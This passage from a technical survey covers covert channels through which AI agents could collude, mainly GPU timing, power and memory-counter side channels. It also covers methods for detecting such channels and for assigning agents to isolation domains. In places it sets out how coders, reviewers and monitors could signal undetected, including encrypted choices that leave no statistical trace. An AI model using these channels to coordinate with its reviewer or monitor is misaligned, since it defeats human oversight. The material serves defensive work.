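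When agents check each other, this could expose a verdict before it is final. If C1's code runs on the machine that converts R1's output to text, C1 might read R1's reasoning and adjust its next submission to suit. A sandbox that stops C1 from opening R1's files does not by itself prevent this. In both studies, however, people designed the spy program.

### Sharing one graphics processor

When several programs share a GPU, they often take short turns running on it. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues) showed that a program can learn about another program on the same GPU by timing its own turns. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out which instructions an agent sharing the GPU was following.

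The secret was a rule in the agent's prompt that told it either to ask for approval before any consequential action or to act first. The server had processed and cached the rule before the spying began, so from then on the agent read the same text in both cases. The timing still differed because the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The cached rule affected which experts the model chose, and hence how long the computation took. The spy repeatedly ran a tiny program on the same A100 and recorded how long each run took.

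In the main test, which covered actions that nobody had approved, the spy identified the right rule with 94.17% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two rules, so guessing would score 50%. The spy still reached 88.82% on tasks where the agent's decisions could not reveal its rule because both rules led to the same decision.

The spy was given both candidate rules, the tasks and their order, and had rehearsed each task under both rules on the same GPU. No third program ran alongside. The spying was also easy to notice, because it raised the agent's median response time from about 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the spy paused longer between measurements, its accuracy dropped to 62.5%. The serving software ran each expert as a separate piece of work. Fu and colleagues found that a widely used alternative issued the same sequence of work at every step, though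 they checked this in a different phase of the computation. The result is more a warning about one configuration than an estimate of the risk in an ordinary deployment.

### Partitions on one chip

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a chip into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* points out that the parts still share power regulation, cooling, firmware and the connection to the rest of the computer.

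Fu and colleagues placed a second spy in a neighbouring partition, where its timings showed no trace of the agent. They then replaced the agent with a deliberate sender, which switched between heavy computation and rest in half-second slots, sending one bit per slot, or 2 bits per second. An observer in the neighbouring partition read the power use of the whole circuit board and recovered all 25,920 bits of the message. Power is neither stored state nor elapsed time, so this channel does not fit neatly into the usual division between storage and timing channels.

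A partition that hides an agent's ordinary work may still let through a signal that the agent sends deliberately. A failed side-channel attack therefore does not show that two cooperating agents have no channel.

Partitions also share some circuits that are much faster than a power gauge. Grace Hopper counts how often the GPU uses each region of the main memory, and moves a region once its count reaches a threshold. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all partitions share one limited pool of counters. A sender can signal by using up counters so that the receiver's data fail to move when they should. This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and a faster version carried 15,500 with about 5% errors.

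NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the findings a security issue, because the leakage is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not require customers to share NVLink. The coarseness matters little for cooperating agents, because at 8,500 bits per second they could send about a page of text every few seconds. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, also got information past MIG's cache partitions by using memory barriers, which are instructions that keep memory operations in order.

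### Separate graphics processors

Giving each agent its own GPU removes the channels inside the chip but not those that use the connections between chips. A sender can signal over NVLink by transmitting heavily or staying quiet, while a receiver times its own transfers over the same link. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), the receiver's transfer took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was quiet and 68,000 when it was busy. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues made the signaling faster by sending in parallel.

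Zhang and colleagues also detected a neighbour's NVLink traffic from a separate virtual machine in Google's cloud, but only by reading traffic counters, which required the spy to use an older driver. They tested P100 and V100 GPUs, which use the first two generations of NVLink, and left later generations for future work.

GPUs without such a link may still use the same main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a program on one GPU timed its own reads from main memory while another GPU wrote there. The reads slowed down when the writes covered many memory pages, but hardly at all when the same volume of data went to a few pages. This is probably because the hardware must look up the location of each new page in tables stored in the same memory.

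Two cooperating programs sent 20 bits per second this way with almost no errors. Without any cooperation, the spy could rank a language model's replies by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). It could also detect refusals with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy, provided that they were shorter than the model's answers. The full attack worked on about two-thirds of fresh runs. It needed a model that kept writing to main memory while it generated text. A production set-up with vLLM, which wrote in bursts, gave too weak a signal.

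### How much the hardware channels carry

A raw bit rate overstates what a noisy channel delivers, because the sender must spend some bits on correcting errors. If a fraction p of the bits arrive flipped, the errors are independent, and a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1, the highest reliable rate is

C = R × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

where R is the raw rate. For 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, the bracket is about 0.76 and C is about 6,100. The last column below applies this formula to each measurement.

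| Shared resource | Study | Raw bits per second | Errors | Reliable bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | Zhang and colleagues | 70,590 | 4.78% | 51,000 |
| NVLink | *Beyond the Bridge* | 45,500 | 3.22% | 36,000 |
| Memory-use counters across partitions | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 |
| GPU driver across partitions | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 |
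| Main memory, separate GPUs | Song and colleagues | 20 | Near zero | About 20 |
| Board power across partitions | Fu and colleagues | 2 | None seen | About 2 |

Particular programs achieved these rates, mostly on machines with little other traffic. A better program could exceed them, and a busy server would reduce them. Even the slowest channel can deliver a one-bit verdict in half a second, or a 128-bit password in about a minute.

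People designed the sender, the receiver and the code between them in all of these experiments, and there appears to be no public report of an AI agent signalling through hardware unprompted. One obstacle is that agents often lack direct access to the GPU. The programs in the experiments ran their own code on it, whereas an agent's tools often run in a sandbox with only an ordinary processor. Such an agent affects the GPU indirectly, by giving the model more or less text to process. Agents that train models or optimise GPU software do have direct access, and the main obstacles for them are skill and motive. Nazaraliyev and colleagues have published their code, which reduces the skill needed.

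## How conflicting channels are found

An operator has to find the channels that join conflicting pairs of agents in a particular deployment. The operator can examine the design, listing what the agents share and tracing which agents can affect which others. The operator can also examine behaviour, testing whether the agents' actions are more closely coordinated than their tasks explain. The design methods come mostly from the 1980s, when engineers were building computers to hold files at several levels of secrecy.

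### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) organizes the search as a table. Each row is one attribute of a shared resource, because one program may see a file's size while another sees only whether it is locked. Each column is an operation, such as opening or locking a file. The analyst uses the description of each operation to mark which attributes it reads and which it changes. An attribute can carry a message only if it is both changed and read, so the analyst can discard any row without both marks.

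For a team of agents, it is more convenient to give each agent a column and mark what its tools let it do. Suppose C1, C2 and D can upload packages to a cache that all six agents read, and C2 and R1 run their tests through the same queue.

| Resource and attribute | C1 | C2 | R1 | R2 | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache: contents | Both | Both | Reads | Reads | Both | Reads |
| Test queue: length | – | Both | Both | – | – | – |
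| Package cache: which packages load quickly | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |

An agent that can change an attribute can signal to any other agent that can read it. C1, C2 and D can therefore signal to every other agent through the contents of the cache. This channel alone connects seven of the nine conflicting pairs: C1–R1, C2–R2, D–C1, D–C2, M–C1, M–C2 and M–D. It does not connect M–R1 or M–R2, because neither the reviewers nor the monitor can upload anything.

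The analyst then adds flows that pass through other agents. R1 can lengthen the test queue by submitting jobs. C2 notices the delay and can upload a package, which M can read, so R1 can reach M through C2. That makes eight pairs. This flow can exist even if C2 is not colluding. If C2 uploads its work later when tests are slow, M can see the effect of R1's jobs in the timing of the packages.

Kemmerer's rule for this step is called the transitive closure. Because M reads something that C2 can change, M also counts as an indirect reader of everything C2 reads. The analyst repeats the step until no new marks appear. At this stage, the table should also include permitted channels, since an agent can pass on what it legitimately receives.

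The last row joins all nine pairs. Fetching a package makes it load sooner for the next agent, so an agent can change this attribute just by reading. An analyst who listed the cache as a single resource, with R1, R2 and M as read-only users, would miss this. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in July, when they withdrew the shared login but agents could still write through folder names.

### From a mark in the table to a working channel

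A mark in the table shows only that a channel is possible. For a storage channel, Kemmerer requires that the sender and receiver can access the same attribute, that the sender can force it to change, and that the receiver can detect the change. They also need a way to start communicating and stay synchronized, and a slower channel is enough for this. For a timing channel, both need a clock, and the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver waits. The table helps with checking access and change, but working out how two programs would synchronize takes what Kemmerer calls "imagination and insight".

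Kemmerer lets the analyst dismiss a candidate if it conveys nothing useful, if the sender and receiver are the same program, or if the two are already allowed to communicate. The last reason is unsafe when one agent checks another. C1 is allowed to send code to R1, but the two still conflict, so the operator should keep any other path between them on the list.

Kemmerer's analysis of a sample system with eight file operations left two potential storage channels: whether a file was locked and which programs had it open. Applying the analysis to a real design, for a secure network front end, revealed channels of up to 5,000 bits per second, although 20 was typical. The designers then blocked the channels or reduced their capacity.

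Kemmerer does not claim that the method finds everything. The method assumes a single processor that runs one program at a time, whereas agents run on many machines at once. Kemmerer also applies it to timing channels, but UT Austin's lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels* state that it works only for storage channels. The table can include waiting time as an attribute, as the last row above does, but only if the analyst thinks to add it.

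The result also depends on how accurately the documents describe the system. For Secure Xenix, a hardened relative of Unix, a matrix built from the manuals missed about half of the operations that affected one internal variable and a third of those that affected another. An automated analysis of the source code found the missing operations. Operators who rent model servers or package services often have only the manual and not the source code.

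### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stricter standard in 1982. One party does not interfere with another if its actions make no difference to anything the other observes. To apply this to C1 and R1, let w be any sequence of actions by all the agents that ends with R1 observing something, and let w/C1 be the same sequence with C1's actions deleted. C1 does not interfere with R1 if, for every possible w,

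what R1 observes after w = what R1 observes after w/C1

Because the condition does not refer to specific resources such as files, queues or caches, a proof would rule out every channel from C1 to R1 within the system it describes, including channels that no analyst had imagined. Instead of checking every sequence of actions, the prover can show that each single action by C1 leaves the system in a state that R1 cannot distinguish from the previous one, either immediately or later.

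Proving this for a whole deployment is hard. C1's code has to reach R1, so the condition is false for any worker and its reviewer. The operator would instead have to prove a weaker condition, that C1 affects R1 only through the submitted code. The proof would also need an exact description of everything between the two agents, such as the package server, the model server, the network and the drivers, including how long each operation takes. Every software update could invalidate the proof. Even a shared request quota would make the condition fail, and the failed proof would not show whether the leak is large or trivial.

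Past applications were much smaller. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to an abstract model of the high-level design of the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, a computer designed for security. The model leaves out most of the detail in which hardware channels arise.

An operator can still use the definition as a test. A small program takes R1's place and records every delay, error message and visible file, once while C1 is busy and once while C1 is absent. A consistent difference reveals a channel. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that no channel exists, because C1 may not have done anything that would use it. The test should therefore include a program that tries to signal by every means available to C1.

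### The influence graph

Neither the matrix nor noninterference considers what two agents could accomplish together. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, ranks links between agents by how widely their powers are spread across an organisation. The organisation's resources form a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and individual files or services. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains two different resources, the distance between them is

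distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Two resources that have only the company in common (D = 0) are between 0.5 and 1 apart. Each further level that they share divides the distance by four.

Two agents meet if one can write to a resource that the other reads, or if they can message each other directly. For a shared resource, the influence potential from agent U to agent V is the greatest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. For direct messages, the comparison covers all the actions of both agents. The influence graph has an arrow from U to V if they meet and the potential is at least θ, a threshold the operator chooses.

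Parisel then defines a collusion predicate, a condition that a group of agents either meets or does not. A group meets it if it contains two agents, U and V, for which at least one of these statements is true:

- U can approve something that V wants to access, and U can influence V along the arrows.
- U can approve something that V wants to access, and V can influence U.
- U can influence V, and the powers within their reach extend into two areas that the operator's policy keeps apart.

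In the six-agent team, the second statement would apply to C1 and R1. R1's approval lets C1's code through, so C1 gains by influencing R1.

The operator has to supply the tree, the sensitivity labels, the list of who can approve what, and the areas to keep apart. Parisel cautiously assumes that an agent can draw on all the powers of any agent it can influence. Direct messaging counts as influence in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. The predicate identifies arrangements in which collusion could be harmful, but a positive result does not mean that anyone has colluded or that data have travelled along the path.

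Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company rather than a test on working agents. The company's ten agents have five meetings, four of which become arrows. In the fifth, an agent that decides on requests writes to a queue that the requesting agent reads. Parisel calls this meeting genuine but draws no arrow because its potential is about 0.014, far below the example's threshold of 0.219.

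This is a serious gap for detecting collusion, because the potential measures the spread of the agents' powers, not how much they can tell each other. If the six-agent team's files all belong to one project at depth three, no potential within the team can exceed 2/128, or about 0.016. With the example's threshold, the team would then have no arrows, even though the contents of its cache connect seven conflicting pairs.

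Lowering θ can only add arrows to the graph, and at zero every meeting becomes an arrow. The predicate then tends to flag ordinary review. In Parisel's example of a manipulated decision, a requester submits evidence to the agent deciding on its request, which is how most reviews work. The graph is better for ranking the links that a matrix has already found, because it shows where collusion would give the agents the widest powers.

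### Estimating what a channel can carry

Once analysts have found a channel, they can estimate its capacity from how many different signals the sender can produce and how long each takes. Kemmerer works through the case of two programs that take turns on a processor. The sender signals by how long it keeps the processor before handing it over. Suppose each handover takes 1,000 microseconds and both programs can measure time to the microsecond. To send b bits at once, the sender needs 2ᵇ different durations, so allowing for the longest one gives

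rate = b / (1,000 + 2ᵇ) bits per microsecond

With one bit per turn, the channel carries 998 bits per second. With eight it carries 6,369, and with twelve it drops to 2,354 because the longest signals take too long. An analyst who considered only an on-off signal would underestimate this channel by a factor of six. But Kemmerer assumed that nothing else was running and that the handover time never varied, so the same scheme would be slower on a busy machine.

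Measuring the residual capacity behind a boundary calls for an experiment. The tester sends known bits and compares them with the bits that the receiver recovers. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, scores the comparison by mutual information:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the share of trials in which the sender sends x and the receiver records y, while p(x) and p(y) are the overall shares of x and y. I is zero if the receiver's bits are independent of the sender's. It is one bit per signal if the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often and every bit arrives correctly. In a short test, chance alone makes the two sets of bits look slightly related, so Metere subtracts the excess expected from chance, which is about 0.72/n bits for one-bit signals after n trials.

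A score of zero covers only the signalling schemes the tester tried. Metere also points out that no countermeasure reaches zero for an agent free to communicate, since the agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

Very weak channels matter if agents have enough time. A receiver that gets 56% of one-bit signals right, where guessing would give 50%, obtains only about 0.01 bit per signal. At one signal per second, this still adds up:

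0.01 bit per second × 86,400 seconds = 864 bits, or 108 bytes, a day

With efficient coding, sending a 128-bit password through this channel would take about three and a half hours. A simple verdict could be sent without clever coding by repeating one bit for about three minutes, which would let the receiver read it correctly 95% of the time. Over the eight weeks or so that OpenAI's first message board lasted, the channel could have carried about 6,000 bytes, or two or three pages of text. Yet in a test of 100 signals, chance alone would produce a score nearly as high as this channel's. The tester would need several hundred signals to be reasonably sure that the channel exists.

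The analyst therefore has to multiply the rate by the time agents can use the channel, and consider all the routes between a pair of agents together. A path through other agents can carry no more than its slowest link, but the capacities of separate paths add up. Kemmerer expected designers to use the estimate to decide whether to block a channel, add noise to it or ignore it. Ignoring slow channels may be reasonable when the aim is to protect a large file, but it is much harder to justify when a single bit could decide a review.

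### Black-box testing for covert collusion

Statistical tests can look for collusion without a list of shared resources. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for agents that different organisations run on the same infrastructure. The test is black-box, meaning that the monitor cannot look inside the models. It sees some of their messages, tool calls and timings, and combines five kinds of evidence:

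- Whether an agent's outputs predict the outcome across repeated runs, measured by mutual information.
- Whether the pattern disappears when the monitor shuffles the agents' identities.
- Whether the wording of messages differs statistically from normal wording.
- Whether the agents act at unusual times or rates.
- Whether their sequences of tool calls, or the details they give to tools, are unusual.

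A trained classifier turns this evidence into one score. The monitor sets the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of control episodes, in which the agents have no reason to collude, trigger it. The planned experiments cover simulated auctions, peer review and code review, with 4 to 16 agents. For up to eight rounds, an adversary that knows how the detector works rewrites its own code to lower the score while still passing a minimum amount of information.

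Ghanem has not yet measured how accurate the detector is. The figures in the results tables are labelled as illustrative placeholders, to be replaced once the experiments have run. Alam and Sethi tested a detector that looks for unusual timing in how virtual machines use shared hardware. They report high accuracy, but on three kinds of channel that they had built themselves. A detector that recognises familiar channels may still miss one that agents invent.

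An operator who runs all six agents has some advantages over Ghanem's monitor. It can keep complete logs, and if it hosts the models it can inspect their internal activity, as Rose and colleagues do. But R1's verdict should depend on C1's code, so the operator must test whether anything else C1 does helps predict the verdict once the code is taken into account. Shuffling identities makes little sense for agents with different jobs, but the operator could match C1's behaviour in one run with R1's verdict on the same code in another run. The control episodes should use the same models, since agents with the same training may behave alike without communicating.

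False alarms limit what the operator can do with the result. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest reviews, an operator with 10,000 of them a day would get about ten false alarms. If agents colluded in only one review a day, about ten in every eleven alarms would be false, even if the detector never missed a case.

### Why some collusion escapes statistical tests

Ghanem also derives a limit that applies to any test of this kind, however well designed:

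share of colluding cases detected ≤ α + √(ε / 2)

The false-alarm rate is α, and ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, which measures how different their records look on average. ε is zero if the two are statistically identical.

A test flags some set of possible records. If honest and colluding agents produce records in that set almost equally often, the test must flag both almost equally often. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two rates to √(ε / 2). If ε is 0.005, the difference is at most five percentage points, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 6% of colluding cases.

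From this, Ghanem argues that agents can always communicate at some rate without being detected. Sending more information generally makes agents behave less like honest ones, but below a certain rate they can keep ε too small for any test to be useful. Access to tools makes detection harder, because agents can spread a signal over more kinds of action and alter each one less.

The argument is weaker for a monitor that can observe many rounds, because the limit applies to the whole record it examines and small differences add up. If each round independently adds 0.005 to ε, after 100 rounds ε is 0.5 and the limit rises from five to 50 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. The higher limit allows a better test but does not guarantee detection. Ghanem therefore suggests linking records across sessions, because colluders can otherwise stay hidden by sending a little in each one.

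Longer observation does not help if the signal leaves no statistical trace. Suppose C1 normally chooses at random between two equally good sources for a package. If it lets an encrypted bit decide instead, its choices still look random, and ε stays at zero however long the monitor watches. To do this, the colluders would need a shared key and a very good idea of how honest agents behave. Agents that improvise may have neither, and the July message board would have been obvious to anyone who looked for it.

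### Resources nobody listed

The matrix has no row for a resource the analyst has overlooked. A noninterference proof covers only the system it describes. Parisel's graph covers only recorded permissions and known message paths, so it would not normally include a processor that two agents can slow down for each other. Statistical tests depend less on the analyst's list of resources, but they still need a record of the behaviour that carries the signal, and a log of messages and tool calls will not show how long each processor cache read took.

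Engineers encountered this problem on Multics, an operating system begun in the 1960s. An account on Multicians, a website about its history, describes a demonstration in which two programs signalled through page faults, which delay a program when it needs data that are not in main memory. Text typed into one program came out of the other a little later, with an occasional X where a character was lost. The same method would have worked with demand for the processor or the loading of a disk cache, so closing one route would have left the others. The writer concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel", since one program's activity can make another wait.

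An analyst can find shared resources that no access list mentions by looking for places where one system might have to wait for another. Network logs, login records, configuration files and supplier bills can reveal others. Operators can also have agents search for channels, much as OpenAI plans to use its models to test its boundaries. None of these methods would reliably have found the memory-use counters that carry messages between partitions of a Grace Hopper chip. That channel became known only when Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied the hardware.

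A safer starting point is to treat every pair of agents as joined unless the operator can name what separates them at each layer, from stored files down to the chip. This produces some false conflicts, and the operator may pay for separation it did not need, but it leaves far fewer resources to discover. If C1 and R1 run on separate machines, an unknown counter inside either machine cannot by itself join them, so the search can focus on the services and connections that still link them.

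## How agents are assigned to isolation domains

Once an operator knows which agents must not collude, it has to decide which agents may share a domain. Giving every agent its own domain is safest, but extra domains cost money and slow the system down. Operators therefore usually aim for the fewest domains that separate every pair that must not collude.

Mathematicians have long studied this problem as graph colouring. A conflict graph is a diagram with one point per agent and a line between every conflicting pair. Colouring it means giving each point a colour so that no two joined points share one. If each colour stands for an isolation domain, any valid colouring separates all the conflicting pairs. The smallest number of colours that works, called the graph's chromatic number, is the fewest domains the operator can use.

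### Colouring the six-agent team

In the six-agent team, M conflicts with all five other agents, so it needs a domain to itself. The other four conflicts form a chain:

R1 – C1 – D – C2 – R2

Neighbours in the chain must be in different domains, so two alternating domains are enough for the chain. M has its own domain, which makes three: {C1, C2}, {R1, R2, D} and {M}.

Two domains would not be enough, because M, C1 and R1 all conflict with one another and each needs a different domain. A group in which every pair conflicts is called a clique, and the size of the largest clique is a lower bound on the number of domains. Here the bound is three, so the three-domain assignment uses as few domains as possible. Some sets of agents need more domains than the bound. For example, five agents in a ring, each conflicting only with its two neighbours, have no clique larger than two but still need three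 domains.

The number of domains needed depends on which conflicts the operator lists. If C1 and C2 write the same program separately so that the operator can compare the results, they must be independent of each other too. C1, C2, D and M then form a clique, so the team needs four domains, for example {C1, R2}, {C2, R1}, {D} and {M}.

The original list also leaves an indirect path from C1 to D. With only three domains, D has to share one with both reviewers. C1 may send code to R1, and R1 could pass something hidden in that code to D, which is supposed to decide independently of C1. An operator who wants to prevent this can list D–R1 and D–R2 as conflicts. C1, R1, D and M then form a clique, so the team again needs four domains: {C1, C2}, {R1, R2}, {D} and {M}.

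For larger teams, a greedy algorithm can assign agents to domains quickly. It takes the agents one at a time and puts each in the first domain that contains no agent it conflicts with, opening a new domain if there isn't one. The number of domains is at most one more than the largest number of conflicts any agent has.

How close the algorithm comes to the minimum depends on the order in which it takes the agents. For the six-agent team, taking the agents with the most conflicts first produces three domains, but the order R1, C2, C1, D, R2, M produces four. R1 and C2 do not conflict, so the algorithm puts them in the same domain. C1 conflicts with R1, so it goes in a second. D conflicts with an agent in each of these, so it goes in a third. R2 can join C1, but M needs a fourth. At least one order always produces the minimum, but finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem.

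### Domains with limited room

Colouring sets no limit on how many agents a domain holds. If a hundred copies of the six-agent team had no conflicts with one another, three domains would still satisfy the colouring, with 300 agents in one of them.

Assigning agents to domains with limited capacity is a problem called bin packing with conflicts, which Doron-Arad and Shachnai (2023) define in *Approximating Bin Packing with Conflict Graphs via Maximization Techniques*. Each item has a size between 0 and 1, and some pairs of items conflict. The task is to divide the items among as few bins as possible, so that no bin contains a conflicting pair and the sizes in each bin add up to at most 1. For agents, the bins are domains, and an agent's size is the share of a domain's memory or computing power it needs. If all the sizes are zero, the problem becomes graph colouring.

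Suppose each domain can hold at most two of the six agents. M still needs its own domain, and the other five need at least three more, so the minimum is four. Three domains would be enough if only the capacity limit or only the conflicts applied.

A computer can find the best assignment for six agents by checking all 203 ways to divide them into groups. For 20 agents, there are about 52 trillion ways. Exact methods can skip most of these, but no known method avoids a steep rise in computation as agents are added in the hardest cases. Operators of large deployments may therefore have to accept an assignment that is good but not provably the best.

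How close a fast method is guaranteed to come to the minimum number of domains depends on the pattern of conflicts. The table gives guarantees that Doron-Arad and Shachnai list. A ratio of 2 means the method never uses more than twice the minimum.

| Conflict graph | What it means for agents | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicts | Any agents may share a domain | 1.5 |
| Bipartite | Two camps, with conflicts only between the camps | 1.67 |
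| Chordal | Every ring of four or more conflicts has another conflict cutting across it | 2.33 |
| Perfect | The largest clique gives the exact number of colours, for the whole team and for any part of it | 2.445 |
| Any graph | No restriction | Close to the number of agents |

The last row means that, in the worst case, no fast method is guaranteed to do much better than giving every agent its own domain. This assumes that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproven. The six-agent graph is chordal because any ring of four or more agents includes M, which conflicts with every other agent.

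Conflicts make packing harder even when the graph is easy to colour. Without conflicts, fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum once the number of bins is large. Doron-Arad and Shachnai proved that this is impossible in general for bipartite graphs, which describe any deployment made up only of coders and their reviewers. Their method comes within about 39% of the minimum on large bipartite cases.

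A common approach is to colour the graph first and then pack each colour separately, taking the agents from largest to smallest and putting each in the first domain with room. Doron-Arad and Shachnai give a limit for one colour, and adding up the limits for all the colours gives

number of domains ≤ (1 + 2m) × S + k

where m is the size of the largest agent, S is the total size of all the agents, and k is the number of colours. With a hundred teams and agents that each need 5% of a domain, S is 30 and k is 3, so the method uses at most 36 domains. In fact it needs only 30: ten for the 200 coders, fifteen for the 300 reviewers and release agents, and five for the 100 monitors. That is the minimum that capacity allows, so separating the conflicting pairs adds nothing.

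The approach does worse when many agents need more than half a domain. No two of these agents fit in the same domain, so Doron-Arad and Shachnai first put each one in a separate domain and fill the remaining space with smaller agents that do not conflict with it. They then colour and pack the agents that are left. Combining the two approaches lowered the guarantee for perfect graphs from 2.5 to 2.445.

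Typical results can be much closer to the minimum than the guaranteed limits. *A heuristic algorithm for the Bin Packing Problem with Conflicts* (2017) reports tests on interval graphs, in which each item represents a period of time and items conflict if their periods overlap. In one group of ten settings, the better of two methods averaged 2.61% above a lower bound in the hardest setting and matched the bound every time in seven others.

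### The Chinese Wall policy

Financial firms have long had to separate work for competing clients. For example, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), turned this practice into rules that a computer can enforce.

All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any file. After that, the analyst may open only files from a company whose files he has already opened, or from a class in which he has opened nothing. An analyst who has read only about Oil Company A can still read about Bank A, but not about Oil Company B.

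They prove that the smallest number of analysts who can cover every company equals the number of companies in the largest class, since no analyst can take two companies from the same class. This is the clique bound again, with analysts in place of domains. The bound is exact here because companies conflict only with others in their own class, and the classes don't overlap.

Letting analysts choose freely what to read can still require more analysts than necessary. In an example from Brewer and Nash, five analysts cover five car makers, but all five also choose to read about Oil Company A, so none of them may read about Oil Company B. An operator that places agents as they arrive can have the same problem, because early placements that break no rule may force it to open another domain later.

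Conflict classes are too rigid for a team of AI agents because they assume that if A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, then A also conflicts with C. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues, 2024) credits Lin with showing, in the same year as the original policy, that this need not hold. Two readers may each conflict with an author but not with each other, and the same is true of R1 and D with C1. Unlike a set of separate classes, a conflict graph can represent these relationships.

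### Placing virtual machines in a cloud

Cloud providers face a similar problem when they choose which physical server will run each customer's virtual machines. *Mitigating Multi-Tenancy Risks in IaaS Cloud Through Constraints-Driven Virtual Resource Scheduling* (Bijon, Krishnan and Sandhu, 2015) describes a scheduler built for OpenStack, a widely used cloud system, that keeps conflicting virtual machines on different physical servers.

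Each machine has attributes, such as its owner and the sensitivity of its data, and the operator lists which values conflict. In their example, customer 2 conflicts with customers 1 and 3, who may share a host with each other. The scheduler then works in four steps:

1. It divides the values of each attribute into groups without conflicts, such as customers 1, 3 and 6.
2. It combines the groups for different attributes, for instance customers 1, 3 and 6 with highly sensitive data.
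3. It sorts the machines into these combinations.
4. It packs the machines in each combination onto hosts, using several hosts if one is too small.

Bijon and colleagues show that minimising the number of hosts is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. They also identify practical kinds of conflict that a scheduler can handle quickly.

Attributes could make large teams of agents much easier to assign. A deployment of 600 agents might have only four roles: coder, reviewer, release agent and monitor. If coders conflict with reviewers and release agents, and monitors conflict with every other role, the operator has to colour only four points. This rule separates C1 from R2 unnecessarily, but the team still needs only three domains.

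An attacker may try to influence where agents are placed. *Co-Location-Resistant Clouds* (2014) considers an adversary that launches its own virtual machines to spy on others on the same host. It treats secure placement as an online packing problem, in which the scheduler must place each machine without knowing which machines will arrive later. Agents that can start other agents create a similar risk. If C1 started a helper and the scheduler put it in R1's domain, C1 could reach its reviewer through the helper. A helper should therefore inherit all the conflicts of the agent that started it.

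Sometimes the operator doesn't have enough domains to separate every conflicting pair, and has to decide which pairs to leave together. With only two domains for the six-agent team, the assignment that leaves the fewest conflicting pairs together is {M, C1, C2} and {R1, R2, D}. It leaves only two, but in both the monitor shares resources with a coder, which may be the worst outcome for safety. The operator therefore has to weigh how much harm each conflict could do, as well as count the conflicts. *Risk-Aware Sensitive Property-Driven Resource Management in Cloud Datacenters* (2025) similarly assigns virtual resources to customers in a way that reduces the risk of data leaking between them.

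Dlamini (2022) found that the time needed to place virtual machines varied with their number and size, and with how much conflict each machine could tolerate.

### Merging domains in an operating system

Operating system designers have to decide which components to separate from each other. *Akira* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups components automatically. Developers specify how much isolation each component needs and which mechanisms can provide it. Akira then runs typical workloads and measures how often each component calls the others.

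Akira first gives every component its own domain, then merges domains to avoid slow calls between them. It ranks the pairs of domains by how often their components call each other and starts with the busiest pair. It merges the two if at least one isolation mechanism suits all their components, then updates the ranking and repeats until no candidates remain. On a smartwatch, this procedure sorted eleven components into four domains, one each for the system's core, the device drivers, the wireless connections and the applications. Controlled connections called bridges carry calls between domains.

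An operator could adapt this procedure for agents, but would have to add a test for conflicts. C1 and R1 may communicate more than any other pair, because C1 submits code and R1 reviews it. Merging by traffic alone would then put them in the same domain. The adapted procedure should not merge two domains if any agent in one conflicts with any agent in the other.

Even then it might not find the fewest domains. If C1 and R2 exchange a lot of data, the procedure might merge them first and then C2 with R1, which leaves {C1, R2}, {C2, R1}, {D} and {M}. Any further merge would put a conflicting pair in the same domain, and the procedure never splits a domain, so it stops at four even though three would be enough.

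The hardware may also limit the number of domains. One of Akira's isolation mechanisms uses a feature of Intel processors that labels areas of memory with protection keys. It had enough keys for 14 component domains, and a test with 15 failed. Jiang and colleagues note that existing techniques can share the keys among more domains. They do not address covert channels, and the four smartwatch domains still run on the same device, so for agents that might signal through timing, Akira's method of forming groups is more useful than its isolation mechanisms.

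### Relays through separately divided resources

Agents share many resources, and different people may manage them. Suppose one engineer divides the package cache and another divides the test queue, each allowing at most two agents per domain:

| Resource | Domains |
|---|---|
| Package cache | {C1, R2}, {C2, R1}, {D}, {M} |
| Test queue | {C1, C2}, {R1, R2}, {D}, {M} |

Both assignments are valid colourings, since no conflicting pair shares a cache or a queue. But C1 shares a cache with R2, and R2 shares a queue with R1. C1 can leave a package in the cache for R2, and R2 can then submit enough test jobs to delay R1's. C1 can therefore reach its own reviewer, R1, through R2, and C2 can reach R2 through R1 in the same way.

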